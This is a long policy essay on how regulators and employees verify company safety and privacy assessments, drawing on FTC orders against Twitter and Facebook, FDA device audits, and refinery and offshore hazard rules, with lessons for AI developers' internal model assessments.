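An FTC order usually settles a case, as it did with Twitter. In 2009 intruders took administrative control of Twitter, which let them read private tweets, reset passwords and post from other people's accounts. The settlement became final in March 2011. According to Hunton's *FTC Accepts Final Settlement with Twitter*, Twitter had to maintain a comprehensive security programme, have an independent auditor assess it every two years for ten years, and stop misrepresenting how well it protected users' information. The order, FTC (2011), also required Twitter to adjust the programme whenever tests or changes in its business made this necessary.

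The company designs the programme and hires the assessor. Its managers sign a statement, called management's assertion, that describes the safeguards in place. The assessor tests those safeguards and writes an opinion for the company and the FTC. The FTC assigns compliance staff to each order, and they also follow press reports and consumer complaints.

The public does not normally see these assessments. The accounting firm PwC marked its 85-page assessment of Twitter for 2017 to 2019 "highly confidential". But federal records law lets outsiders request such documents, and journalists and campaigners have obtained redacted copies, sometimes years later. Outsiders cannot use records requests to obtain California's confidential summaries on internal AI use.

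Twitter paid $150 million in May 2022 for breaking an earlier FTC order. From 2013 to 2019, it had used email addresses that people gave for account security to target advertising. A stricter order replaced the earlier one and runs until at least 2042. The FTC's *Stipulated Order* also requires Twitter to send its assessments and certifications to the Department of Justice.

### Peiter Zatko's disclosure

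In November 2020, Twitter hired Peiter Zatko, a well-known hacker who had worked for the Pentagon's research agency and Google. A few months earlier, teenagers had hijacked the accounts of Barack Obama and other public figures to run a Bitcoin scam. Zatko ran security until January 2022, when Twitter fired him for what it called poor performance.

In July 2022, Zatko sent disclosures to the FTC, the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates what public companies tell investors. Senate committees also received them, and CNN obtained a copy from a congressional aide. His most serious allegation about the order was that Twitter had never complied with it. According to a letter from Senator Ed Markey to regulators, experienced employees had told Zatko this "unequivocally" and said the company was not on track to comply.

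The hearing page for the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Data Security at Risk* (2022) lists two disclosures from Zatko, with 46 exhibits in total. While at Twitter, Zatko had requested one of the attachments, an outside firm's report on the company's handling of disinformation.

In *Questions for the Record*, his written answers to senators, Zatko (2022) described other records that should exist inside Twitter. He wrote that a privacy engineering team created after he arrived had made the first formal measurements of how much user data the company could not account for. Towards the end of 2021, he presented the figures at almost every executive team meeting and described the critical problems in a document for the board's risk subcommittee. If those records match his account, executives could not plausibly say that nobody had told them.

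Zatko testified that Twitter understood only about 20% of the data it collected and that about half its staff, thousands of people, could access user data. He also said that Twitter kept too few logs and so usually could not tell whether an employee had looked at data improperly. Poor logging is a security failure that also deprives whistleblowers of evidence.

The FTC had asked whether Twitter deleted users' information when they left. Nextgov's *Whistleblower Explains How Twitter Easily Skirted FTC’s Data Security Enforcement* (2022) reports Zatko's testimony that the chief privacy officer told him Twitter had deliberately replied that it "deactivated" users. That answer could be literally true while the data stayed on Twitter's servers. Zatko also described Twitter answering a question about a general weakness by presenting one narrow case where it had fixed the problem. To recognize either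 answer as misleading, someone would need to know both what the FTC had asked and how Twitter's systems worked.

Some of this evidence was second-hand. Zatko learned about the "deactivate" answer from the privacy officer and about the years of non-compliance from his staff. At the hearing, Senator Marsha Blackburn asked whether he had ever been in a call or meeting where Twitter misled the FTC. *Why Twitter executives shouldn’t sweat a whistleblower’s Senate testimony too much* (Carpenter, 2022) singled this out as a pointed question. A second-hand report is weaker evidence than the original exchange with the FTC, but it can still be useful to an agency, which can put the privacy officer under oath.

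Twitter denied the allegations. Its main defence was the outside audits filed under the FTC's 2011 order, which it told CNN demonstrated its compliance. It also said that Zatko, its former head of security, had taken no part in the audits and did not fully understand the company's obligations. After the hearing, a spokesperson called his claims "riddled with inconsistencies and inaccuracies" but did not identify any, according to IAPP's *Twitter whistleblower testifies before US Senate Judiciary Committee*.

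Senators Lindsey Graham and Elizabeth Warren, who rarely agree, began work on a tougher regulatory system. Senator Richard Blumenthal urged the FTC to enforce its order, pointing out that the $150 million case concerned advertising and did not fully address the security lapses. The commission does not appear to have published a finding on Zatko's allegations, so the public has no official answer about whether Twitter complied with the order between 2011 and 2022.

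### The staff who kept safeguards in place

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022. That December he reportedly directed staff to give an outside writer "full access to everything at Twitter". Employees gave the writer a company laptop and an internal account, and the plan was to give the writer more privileges than an ordinary employee had.

Longtime members of the security team worried that the arrangement would expose private user information and might violate the order, according to a letter to Congress from the commission's chair, Lina Khan (FTC, 2024). They put safeguards in place, and the outside writers worked through Twitter employees, who searched the systems for them.

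Those employees used the order inside the company, without having to report anything to the government, and this may be its least visible benefit. A chief executive can more easily overrule an engineer who considers a plan unwise than one who warns that it may violate a federal order, because overruling the second puts the company at legal risk.

The FTC learned of the plan from the writers' Twitter posts boasting about their access. The posts seemed to contradict what the company had told the agency about its controls, so compliance staff asked questions and took sworn testimony from former employees. The staff dropped the matter once they learned about the safeguards.

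Many of the people who understood the order had left by then, including the chief privacy officer, the chief information officer and the chief compliance officer. Khan wrote that the company no longer had anyone responsible for adapting its data practices to the order. One departed privacy and security expert testified that Twitter had rushed out Twitter Blue, its paid subscription, without the security and privacy review that its own software process required. The witness needed to know only what steps were required and that the company had not followed them, and did not have to prove that Twitter Blue was unsafe.

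Khan was defending her agency in the letter, which may have shaped her account. CyberScoop's *FTC faces pressure from Twitter, Republicans over privacy investigation* reports that House Republicans accused the commission of harassing Twitter with more than 350 requests for information, including requests for messages about Musk. Twitter had asked a court to end the order and lost. Still, the letter's account of December 2022 rests partly on sworn testimony and reflects poorly on the FTC, which learned of the arrangement only when the writers posted about it.

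### Assessments that found nothing wrong

The audits that Twitter cited had been favourable. In 2021 Ernst & Young certified that Twitter's security controls met or exceeded what the FTC required, according to Bloomberg Law's *Twitter Auditors Missed Lapses Later Exposed by Whistleblower* (2022). The audit covered the two years to 12 September 2021, during which the teenagers hijacked prominent accounts. Much of the released copy is redacted, so outsiders cannot see how the auditors dealt with that attack.

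Similarly, Facebook settled with the FTC over its privacy practices, and a 2012 order required it to have a privacy programme and outside assessments every two years. PwC's 2013 assessment, which became public five years later, found that the company's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance" that they protected users' information (PwC, 2018). PwC used the same wording in its assessment of the two years to 11 February 2017.

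During those two years, Facebook learned that Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm, had obtained the personal data of millions of its users. The data came through a quiz app, which Facebook's rules then allowed to collect information about users' friends. When the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained a redacted copy of the 2017 assessment, it put the number affected at 87 million (EPIC, 2018). Facebook had discovered the transfer in late 2015, according to MIT Technology Review's *A 2017 audit said Facebook's data practices were A-OK* (2018). When the assessment came out, it was unclear whether Facebook had told PwC. The 2015 assessment also missed the problems behind the episode, according to Bloomberg Law.

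PwC's opinion may nevertheless have been correct by the standard it used, which was the programme Facebook's management had described. Suppose a company lists a control requiring staff to review each app before approving it, but no control on what developers do with the data afterwards. An assessor could find that staff had reviewed every app and pass the company, even if developers were selling the data. PwC also stated that it had not examined whether Facebook complied with privacy laws or had interpreted them correctly.

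The quality of the evidence is harder to judge. PwC tested the controls by making inquiries, observing staff and inspecting material. Zatko testified that the FTC's checks on Twitter amounted largely to interview questions, with few measurements. This may be unfair to at least one assessment, since PwC's 2017–2019 report on Twitter has about 55 pages on safeguards and the tests of each. But if Zatko was right that Twitter didn't know what most of its data was, an auditor who thoroughly tested only the well-documented systems would have missed the rest.

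Twitter and Facebook each chose and paid their assessors, which Zatko considered a perverse incentive. An accounting firm that gives a client a failing assessment risks losing the next contract. Wrongly passing a client puts the firm's reputation at risk, but confidentiality reduces that risk because few people who could spot an error ever read the report. An engineer who knew that a control did not work could have spotted such an error, but the assessments were meant only for the company's management and the FTC.

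Zatko proposed that the FTC demand data it can verify and use technical auditors with no ties to the company. He thought one-off fines had done little to change Twitter's priorities, because executives and investors treated them as exceptions that would not affect future revenue. In his experience, the company responded better to recurring fines, bans on making money from particular data, and personal liability for executives. He told senators that Twitter feared the French regulator, which relied on measurements it could audit, far more than it feared the FTC.

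### Facebook's written reviews and their automation

After the Cambridge Analytica scandal, the FTC rewrote its requirements for Facebook. The company agreed to a $5 billion penalty in 2019, and the new order took effect in 2020. The order requires a privacy review of each new or changed product before launch, with a written record of the decisions. Compliance officers summarise the reviews in a quarterly report to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the outside assessor, and the FTC can ask for a copy. Zuckerberg and the compliance officers must certify to the FTC every quarter that the privacy programme meets the order's terms. They face personal civil and criminal penalties for a false certification.

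The order also corrects some weaknesses in the earlier assessments. The FTC must approve the assessor, who has to gather evidence independently and may not rely mainly on what managers assert.

The written review is probably the most useful part for an employee. If a feature's review is dated two days after its launch, she can show a breach without assessing the feature's risks. Certification also makes the timing of a warning important. If she emailed an officer about the missing review on 28 March, the officer would struggle to explain signing a clean certification on 31 March.

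In May 2025 NPR reported, based on internal documents, that Facebook's parent company, Meta, planned to soon automate up to 90% of its risk assessments (Allyn and Bond, 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy and societal*). Until recently, human reviewers had done nearly all of this work, which covered privacy, harm to minors and the spread of misleading content. Ha (2025), in *Meta plans to automate many of its product risk assessments*, linked the privacy reviews to Facebook's 2012 agreement with the FTC.

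Product teams would fill in a questionnaire about a planned change, and an AI system would assess the risks from their answers. According to The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*, Meta replied that it would automate only low-risk decisions, keep people on complex cases and maintain a separate process for the EU. Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, said in IAPP's *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach* that NPR had mischaracterised the plan and that AI was not making risk decisions at the company.

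Meta's and NPR's accounts conflict less than they seem to. If a program sorts proposals by fixed rules that people wrote, Meta can say that people made the risk decisions, and NPR can say that no person reviewed most of the proposals. An outsider cannot tell how good the rules are, or how often a product team describes a risky change as minor.

Automating the reviews would produce more complete records, since software can date and file a review for every change, but those records would be weaker evidence that anybody had thought about the risk. A human reviewer can ask what the questionnaire left out and later testify about the reply. Without that reviewer, the engineers who built the feature are best placed to spot a misleading questionnaire answer, and they may have written it themselves.

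### Attaullah Baig and WhatsApp

Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, sued its owner, Meta, in September 2025. *Lawsuit About WhatsApp Security* (Schneier, 2025) summarises his claims that intruders took over about 100,000 WhatsApp accounts a day in 2022, that up to 400,000 users a day were losing access to their accounts by 2024, and that Meta deliberately left security flaws unfixed in violation of its 2019 settlement with the FTC.

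Baig raised his concerns all the way up to Zuckerberg, and told him that he had reported the company to the SEC. He later informed Meta that he had filed a retaliation complaint with the Department of Labor. Meta fired him in February 2025, less than two months after the first message and one month after the second, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing* (2025). Meta said that it had dismissed him for poor performance and that his claims distorted its security work. The timing suggests retaliation, but managers may have decided to dismiss him before he wrote to Zuckerberg. Performance reviews from before he first raised his concerns would be better evidence for either side.

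On 23 March 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler dismissed Baig's suit, as Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Ex-Cybersecurity Leader’s Retaliation Lawsuit* (2026) reports. Baig had sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a 2002 law that protects employees of public companies who report certain kinds of fraud or breaches of SEC rules. The judge found that he had not alleged enough facts to show that his warnings concerned either. His reports about cybersecurity did not relate to internal accounting controls, according to Law360's *Baig v. Meta Platforms, Inc. et al*. She did not rule on whether WhatsApp was secure. The dismissal was without prejudice, which allows a revised complaint, and Law360 had listed no further development by June 2026.

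The FTC order gave Baig a specific legal duty to cite and a regulator that could enforce it. But the law he relied on for protection from retaliation covered different wrongs, so it did not automatically protect a warning that Meta was violating the order. (California's SB 53 avoids this mismatch for AI developers by protecting certain reports of violations of the Act itself.) In 2022, Zatko had asked senators to close the gap by adopting the protections in the FTC Whistleblower Act, a bill that would have covered people who report violations of the laws and rules the commission enforces. Congress did not pass it.

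## Medical-device audits that inspectors could not read

For more than forty years, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) required medical-device manufacturers to audit themselves but told its inspectors not to read the audit reports on routine visits. The FDA could instead ask an executive to certify in writing that the audits had taken place. The FTC, by contrast, received the assessments of Twitter and Facebook. The FDA reversed its policy on 2 February 2026, and its inspectors can now read the reports.

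### Three kinds of report and one certificate

The exemption, section 820.180(c) of the FDA's regulations, took its final form in 1996 and covered reports of management reviews, internal audits and supplier audits. In a management review, senior executives considered whether the company's system for controlling quality was working. In an internal audit, trained people checked whether a department followed the required procedures and whether those procedures were adequate. The auditors could not be directly responsible for the work they checked. Some companies called this rule impractical for small firms, but the FDA insisted on it, even if a firm had to hire outsiders. Many companies used supplier audits to check the firms that sold them parts or services.

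If the FDA asked, "an employee in management with executive responsibility" had to sign a certificate, according to the text of the rule in MedTech Intelligence, a trade publication. The executive gave the dates of the reviews and audits and certified that the company had performed and documented them and had undertaken any necessary corrections.

The FDA had proposed a statement that corrective action "has been taken", but changed the wording to "undertaken" after companies objected that some corrections take a long time. Under the final wording, an executive could truthfully sign the day after the company began a two-year redesign.

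Inspectors may not have asked for certificates often. A policy guide, FDA (2007), told district staff to consult headquarters before requesting one.

### What inspectors could still examine

The FDA exempted the audit reports mainly to encourage candour, and AI developers can make the same argument for keeping their assessments private. In 1996 the FDA wrote that leaving the reports unread "may help ensure that the audits are complete and candid". Companies had also raised concerns about liability and self-incrimination. They warned that parts makers with few customers in the device industry might stop selling to it if the government could read the findings of supplier audits.

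Public Citizen's Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, instead wanted both the FDA and the public to have access to internal audits, according to The Gray Sheet's *Manufacturer's Internal QS Audit Reports Should Be Public Information*. In response to a similar comment, the FDA said that disclosure would defeat the purpose of the system.

Inspectors could still read the written procedures for audits and reviews, the dates of each audit and repeat audit, customer complaints, and investigations of defects. They could also read the records of any correction that followed an audit. FDA's *Questions and Answers on Current Good Manufacturing Practice Requirements* gives an example from drug manufacturing, where a similar policy applies. If an internal audit finds a problem with a mixing step and the company changes the mixing time, inspectors may see the new instructions and any investigation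 of the affected batches.

An inspector could therefore trace a correction but could not discover a finding that managers had ignored. If an audit identified six problems and the company corrected four, the inspector would see only the records of those four corrections, while someone who had read the audit report would know that two problems remained.

The FDA was strict about the procedures because it would not see the results. A company broke the rules if its procedures called for a review at "appropriate stages" without defining those stages. California's SB 53 has no such express rule.

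The FDA could obtain companies' audit reports in litigation, with a warrant, or in certain investigations of clinical trials. A columnist in MedTech Intelligence therefore overstated the exemption by telling companies that they "never" had to share audit results with the agency. Auditors already had a reason to write guardedly, and the exemption only made it less likely that the regulator would read their reports.

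The exemption may also have weakened the duty to keep the reports. Section 820.180 required companies to keep records for the expected life of the device, and for at least two years. But the exemption began "This section does not apply to the reports", which, read literally, also exempted the reports from the retention rule. SB 53 leaves a similar gap for assessments of internal AI models.

### Why the FDA dropped the exemption

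The Quality Management System Regulation replaced the 1996 rules with an international standard, ISO 13485, plus some American additions. The FDA's main aim was to align its requirements with those of other countries. The agency estimated in *Medical Devices; Quality System Regulation Amendments* (2024) that the change would save about $532 million a year after costs.

Many companies and other commenters asked the FDA to keep the exemption. Several argued that audit and management-review reports would become less complete or less useful if inspectors could read them. The FDA gave four main replies:

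- Foreign regulators had never granted this exemption, and neither had the auditors in a shared inspection programme that the United States runs with four other countries.
- Companies kept these reports in the ordinary course of business, so producing them would not be a large burden.
- Inspectors could already see much of the underlying data, including complaints, defects and corrections.
- Thorough audits and reviews were fundamental to the "culture of quality" that the FDA expected of every company.

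These replies answer a complaint about cost well, but they hardly address candour. The FDA offered no evidence that auditors write as frankly for a regulator as for their own managers, and it did not explain why its earlier reasoning no longer applied. The first reply is also weaker for a company that sells only in the United States, because foreign regulators may never have seen its reports.

That reply suggests a way to test the argument. If access by regulators makes audits less candid, companies that export devices should have been writing blander reports for years than those that sell only at home. The FDA cited no such comparison. Its 2007 guide, which covers every industry it regulates, remains on its website with a note about the new device rule, so the agency appears to have kept the older policy for drug makers. That would be odd if it had concluded that access does not make audits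 less candid.

The final rule keeps the confidentiality protections for records that companies give the FDA. The FDA may now see device audits, but they remain private.

### The first inspections

FDA's *Quality Management System Regulation* (2026) confirms that inspectors may now read all three kinds of report, including those from before February 2026. The auditors who wrote the older reports had good reason to expect that inspectors would not see them on routine visits. Similarly, a promise of privacy in today's rules may not protect what an AI company's staff write if lawmakers later change those rules.

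At an online industry meeting in April (FDA, 2026), the agency's Keisha Thomas said that inspectors were expected to review how a company handles audits and management reviews during "baseline" inspections, which cover a fixed list of topics, and during inspections before the FDA approves certain devices. The FDA's manual for inspectors, *Inspection of Medical Device Manufacturers* (2026), includes internal audits and management reviews in the minimum list for both. On other visits, the inspector decides whether to review them. Thomas gave the example of a design flaw that leads to a major recall, after which an inspector might examine how the company had audited its design work.

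*FDA official details top observations from QMSR inspections* (Eglovitch, 2026) reported that the FDA had carried out just over 100 inspections under the new rule by 6 May. Inspectors most often found problems with risk management, then with outsourcing. Thomas told that conference that inspectors needed a reason to open the audit files, such as a violation in risk management. This seems narrower than her answer in April, but the two are compatible if inspectors always check that a company has an audit process and open the reports only when something looks wrong.

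The moderator asked whether companies would now be less open in their internal records. Jaimi Gaffe, an attorney at Johnson & Johnson, said the company was training staff about the change and being "more careful" with the language of its audits so that they gave accurate context. Philip Desjardins, a lawyer in private practice, said clients had not raised the issue with him and it was too early to know.

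Gaffe's remark is the most direct evidence so far, but it can be read as support for either side. An auditor might replace "the team ignored this alarm" with "the team silenced this alarm after two false alerts", which is more accurate, or with "alarm response could be improved", which is less useful. Counting findings before and after February 2026 would not show which side is right, because a fall could mean safer factories or more timid auditors. The worry about candour would look much stronger if findings fell while recalls for defects that an audit should have caught stayed level.

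### What a certificate can establish

A truthful certificate under the old rule showed that the company had done the audit. An inspector could also compare the date with the company's written schedule to see whether the audit was on time. But the certificate did not show whether the auditors had examined everything they were supposed to, or whether their report was accurate. The line about corrections showed that the company had begun to act on any findings that required action, but not whether it had done enough.

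The columnist in MedTech Intelligence called the executive who signs the "Chief Jailable Officer". The main danger to that executive came from general criminal law, under which knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement to a federal agency is punishable by up to five years in prison. An executive who signed carelessly but honestly would not have committed that crime. However, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Park* (1975) that executives can be guilty of a misdemeanour under food and drug law if they had the authority to prevent or correct a violation, even if they took no part in it. The FDA cited the case in 1996 when it explained that top managers could delegate quality work but remained responsible for it.

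An AI executive would face less personal risk under SB 53, which sets no criminal penalty for signing a false certificate.

Suppose a device maker certified that it had audited its design department on 12 and 13 May. An engineer in that department might know that the auditors arrived in June, after the product had shipped, or that the lead auditor was her own manager. She could report either fact without having read the audit, and an inspector could check the date against the company's records. If the date was correct, she could confirm that the audit took place, but not that it was done well.

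She would also need to know what the executive had certified. The certificate went to the FDA, and the exemption did not require the company to show it to staff. The company did not have to sign one until the FDA asked, whereas Facebook's chief executive must certify compliance every quarter.

### A certificate for an AI risk assessment

An AI developer could sign a similar certificate each quarter and post it where all staff can read it. The example below is for an invented company whose framework requires an assessment before more than fifty engineers use a new model.

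| Text of the certificate | Could staff check it? |
|---|---|
| 1. This certificate covers version 3 of Model K, which we use only inside the company. | Yes, anyone who uses the model |
| 2. The safety team tested this version from 1 to 12 March 2027 and signed its report on 15 March. | Yes, the testers; engineers who ran the test machines could confirm the testing dates |
| 3. The fifty-first engineer received access on 18 March. | Yes, staff who manage accounts; any engineer could report earlier access of her own |
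| 4. The team completed 22 of the 24 tests in its plan of 20 February. The report explains why it did not complete the other two. | Only the testers |
| 5. Ana Ruiz and Tom Hale signed the report. Neither works on building or launching Model K. | Yes, most of their colleagues |
| 6. The report called for five safeguards. Four were working by 18 March, and work on the fifth had begun. | Partly; engineers could check the safeguards they run |
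| 7. The report describes the test results fairly. | Only people who have seen both |
| 8. The head of research read the report before approving wider access. | Hardly anyone |
| 9. On 29 March I compared lines 2 to 6 with the original records. | Partly, staff who keep those records |
| Signed by the chief safety officer, 31 March 2027 | Yes, everyone can see who signed |

The certificate contains no test results, so it gives the safety team little reason to write a blander report. It does reveal that Model K exists, so a company that keeps the model secret from most of its staff would have to restrict the certificate to staff who already know about the model.

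Lines 2 and 3 are most useful together. If fifty-one engineers already had access on 10 March, the company had broken its own rule, and several of those engineers could prove it from their account histories. Line 6 avoids the ambiguity of "undertaken" by separating finished safeguards from unfinished ones. Line 9 makes it harder for the officer to argue later that she relied in good faith on what colleagues told her.

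Few employees could check lines 7 and 8, but a tester who knew that the report had left out a bad result could point to a specific false statement signed by a named person. Including these lines carries some risk, because hundreds of engineers might confirm the dates and assume that somebody had checked the rest.

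## Workers' right to read hazard studies in chemical plants and on oil platforms

American refineries and chemical plants must let workers read the company's studies of what could burn, explode or leak, whereas device makers could keep both an audit and its certificate from their own staff. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety regulator, introduced this right in its 1992 rule on process safety management. Elected safety representatives on British oil platforms have a similar right, introduced after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988. Neither country requires companies to publish these studies, so the rules are still private process requirements.

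### The American rule

The rule applies to any process that involves at least a listed quantity of a dangerous chemical, such as 1,500 pounds of chlorine, and to most processes with 10,000 pounds or more of flammable gas or liquid in one place. The employer must carry out a process hazard analysis, a systematic study of how the process could fail and what would happen if it did. According to eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, the employer can choose from several methods, such as a checklist or a fault tree, which traces an accident back to the failures that could cause it. The team doing the analysis must include someone who knows the method and at least one employee with experience of that process.

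The employer must then resolve the team's recommendations in a timely manner, document how it did so, write a schedule for the work and explain the changes to the operators and maintenance staff they may affect. A team must update the analysis at least every five years. The employer must keep every analysis, and the record of how it resolved each recommendation, for as long as the process exists.

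Every three years the employer must also certify that it has checked its own compliance with the rule. At least one person who knows the process carries out this audit and writes a report, and the employer documents its response to each finding. The employer needs to keep only the two latest reports, so a company that audited itself in 2020, 2023 and 2026 could throw away the 2020 report.

The employer must consult workers and their representatives about the hazard analyses, and give them access to the analyses and all other information the rule requires it to produce. Suppose an analysis recommends a second alarm on a chlorine tank, and the company schedules it to be working by 1 June. An operator who reads the schedule can check the tank on 2 June. She can also check whether the analysis describes the tank correctly, and whether the colleague it names as the team's experienced operator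 ever attended a meeting. She can therefore start to answer all four of a checker's questions, including whether the process affected a decision.

Before bringing the chemicals into a new plant, the employer must also confirm that it has done the hazard analysis and has resolved or implemented the recommendations. American AI laws leave the order of such steps to each developer's framework.

The right of access covers trade secrets. The employer must give the people who carry out the analyses, investigations and audits whatever information they need, including trade secrets, but can require them to sign confidentiality agreements. Other employees and their representatives can also see trade secrets in the documents, under procedures taken from OSHA's rule on chemical hazards. An AI developer could use the same kind of agreement to protect its training methods while letting staff read an assessment.

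One weakness of the rule is that it doesn't list acceptable reasons for rejecting a recommendation. OSHA also doesn't approve the analyses. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2014), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot issue fines, pointed out that American plants start operating before any inspector has evaluated their compliance. When OSHA does inspect a plant, its inspectors are supposed to ask for the company's written plan for involving workers and interview employees about it.

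### Safety cases on British platforms

An explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, an oil platform in the North Sea, killed 167 people in July 1988. The British government responded first with the *Offshore Installations (Safety Representatives and Safety Committees) Regulations 1989*, which took effect in September 1989, more than a year before Lord Cullen's public inquiry published its report. Under these regulations, a platform's workers elect safety representatives from among themselves, who get paid time off for this work, according to the Health and Safety Executive's *The offshore installations (safety representatives and safety committee) regulations 1989*. The representatives may investigate accidents and colleagues' complaints, inspect any part of the platform and consult government inspectors.

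Since 1992, operators have also had to write a safety case for each platform. The safety case must show that the operator has identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks, arranged to control them, and set up adequate systems for managing and auditing safety. The operator must reduce each risk to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", which means it may stop only when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. For instance, it could not reject a £1 million valve just because the valve would prevent only £900,000 of expected harm.

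A platform cannot operate until the regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, accepts its safety case. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, acceptance means only that the regulator judges the arrangements would probably achieve compliance if the operator carried them out as described. The regulator doesn't have to be satisfied that the operator will carry them out, and it doesn't certify the platform as safe.

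Workers can see whether the operator does what its safety case describes. *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* entitle a safety representative to see a copy of the safety case and to receive a written summary of its main features. The summary must include any remedial work and its deadline, so a representative can notice a delay without being an expert on blowouts. Later regulations require the safety case itself to summarise how the operator consulted the representatives, who could say so if a consultation had been invented.

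In Norway, elected safety representatives can halt dangerous work until the regulator decides whether it may continue. British safety representatives lacked this power when the board compared the two systems. Under the federal rule, American workers had neither this power nor a legal right to elect safety representatives.

An accepted safety case can describe a platform as being in better condition than it is. British regulators found corroded pipes, worn valves and other neglected equipment on many installations, partly because companies had put off maintenance. The board answered that the system had let the regulator find the problem and press operators to fix it without new legislation. That is a fair defence of the regulator's flexibility, but neither the safety cases nor the representatives had stopped operators from letting the equipment decay.

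### The Richmond refinery fire

On 6 August 2012 a pipe burst at Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California, and a cloud of hot, flammable vapour engulfed 19 employees. Eighteen escaped just before the vapour caught fire, about two minutes after the rupture. The other, a firefighter in protective clothing, got out through the flames. Six employees had minor injuries. In the following weeks about 15,000 people from nearby communities sought medical treatment, and hospitals admitted about 20 of them.

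Sulfur compounds in the hot oil had been thinning the pipe's steel from inside. This corrosion can be up to 16 times faster in carbon steel that contains very little silicon, and the 52-inch section that burst had almost none. Chevron's specialists had understood the danger for years. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) reconstructed what they had recommended and how the company responded.

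| Date | Warning or recommendation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | An inspector found corrosion in the section that later burst, and recommended better steel for that piping at the next shutdown, in 2007 | The shutdown planners refused, and nobody inspected the section again |
| February 2006 | Five specialists recommended sensors that would check the whole line for thin sections | The unit's manager agreed, but Chevron fitted sensors to only a small part of the line, and their data proved unreliable |
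| 30 September 2009 | Chevron's central metallurgists recommended inspecting every component of high-temperature carbon-steel pipes like this one | Chevron did not do this on the line, although it was in the highest priority group |
| Before the 2011 shutdown | The refinery's materials group and a separate review each recommended a more resistant steel | The planners refused again |
| Early 2012 | The leader of a company-wide equipment network found that the refinery was not following the 2009 advice | He met inspection and reliability staff, but not the managers who could order the work |

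Under their procedure, the planners approved work if recorded measurements showed that a pipe would not last until a later shutdown. The measurements for this line came from fittings with more silicon, which corroded slowly. The inspector had entered the 2002 finding as a note, as Chevron's guidelines required, so it never reached the database that the planners consulted. The procedure also led them to refuse, for lack of data, an inspection meant to collect that data.

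In 2011 workers found that the walls of a wider section of the same line had become dangerously thin. Chevron replaced much of that section but left the narrower pipe in service, even though it was made of the same type of steel and carried the same oil.

An operator or union representative with a right to read documents could have compared the 2002 note with the planners' refusal and asked why the planners were relying on measurements from other parts of the line. The right would not have helped the specialists, who already knew what they had recommended. If it were worded like the federal rule, it would probably cover the 2002 note, because the rule requires employers to document inspections. Whether it would cover the 2009 advice is less certain, since a company could argue that the rule had not required anyone to write it.

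The duty to resolve recommendations has a similar gap. It covers only recommendations from the hazard-analysis team, but Chevron's specialists sent theirs to the people planning the shutdowns. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Recommendation Response Evaluation* (2017), a Chevron hazard-analysis team would identify this kind of corrosion only if one of its members happened to know about it.

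The specialists could have appealed to the unit's manager, but none did. Chevron gave every worker the authority to stop unsafe work, but nobody formally used it. On the day of the fire, with the pipe already leaking, some employees recommended shutting the unit down and then left the decision to the managers present.

### California's changes to worker participation

California rewrote its refinery rules after the fire, and the new version took effect in October 2017. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Process Safety Management for Petroleum Refineries* gives an employer only three grounds for rejecting a recommendation from a hazard analysis or another listed review:

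- the analysis behind it contains material factual errors;
- it is not relevant to process safety;
- it is infeasible, for reasons that go beyond cost.

The employer must demonstrate the ground in writing, invite comments from the team that made the recommendation, and record the comments and its final decision. It may also substitute another measure that is at least as protective. For each recommendation it accepts, it must name a person responsible and set a completion date.

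Chevron's planners refused the new steel because their measurements didn't show a need for it. Under the 2017 rule, Chevron could not refuse on that ground unless it showed that the specialists had made a material factual error. The state also required a review of corrosion and other ways equipment deteriorates, so that such advice is more likely to reach a process in which the company has to answer it.

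Workers also gained the right to read the hazard analysis for their work area in that area. They can read the compliance audits and get a written answer to their comments within 60 days. They can report hazards anonymously, and the employer must answer written reports within 30 days. They can also see trade secrets, again under confidentiality agreements. Unions may choose which workers take part in safety teams.

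Companies and unions disagree about what worker participation requires. The United Steelworkers' *California Regulators Fine Refiners for Not Involving Workers in Process Safety Management* describes an industry lawyer's view that refiners need only let workers review and comment on proposals. The union says workers must help develop the plans.

An oil-industry group, the Western States Petroleum Association, sued over the 2017 rule, and the state proposed amendments in response. Under the California Department of Industrial Relations' *Proposed Text* (2025), an employer would allow "effective participation" if it gave advance notice of a safety activity and considered what participants said. The union would lose its right to choose who takes part, and a written company plan, drawn up in consultation with workers, would determine this instead. The proposal appears to leave access to documents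 intact. Choi and Plurkowski (2026), in *California shouldn’t let oil companies rewrite refinery safety rules*, object that regulators made the changes in a secret deal with oil lobbyists. Choi works for an environmental group, and Plurkowski leads a union local that represents workers at three refineries.

The state held a hearing on the amendments in January 2026, but they do not appear to have taken effect. A bill, SB 966, would have protected the existing participation rules by writing them into law. LAist reports that the association opposed the bill, arguing that it would override the industry's 2024 settlement with regulators. The bill stalled in the Assembly on 31 August, according to CalMatters' *SB 966* (2026).

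The dispute matters for AI because a company could satisfy the proposed definition by emailing staff about an assessment, reading their replies the next day and changing nothing. A right to read the finished document is harder to evade because it is easy to tell whether an employee has received it.

### Evidence that participation works

The Chemical Safety Board argues strongly for worker participation, but its evidence is thin. Much of it consists of accident investigations, expert guidance and union officials' testimony. This evidence gives good reason to think that operators know things their managers don't, but it doesn't show how many accidents participation prevents.

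The board also cites a British project from 2010. Over six months, inspectors made 41 inspections of offshore installations run by 25 companies, to examine how well the rules on safety representatives were working and to collect examples of good practice. The representatives welcomed the inspectors' attention. But the project had no comparison group of platforms without representatives, and the board reports no effect on accidents or compliance.

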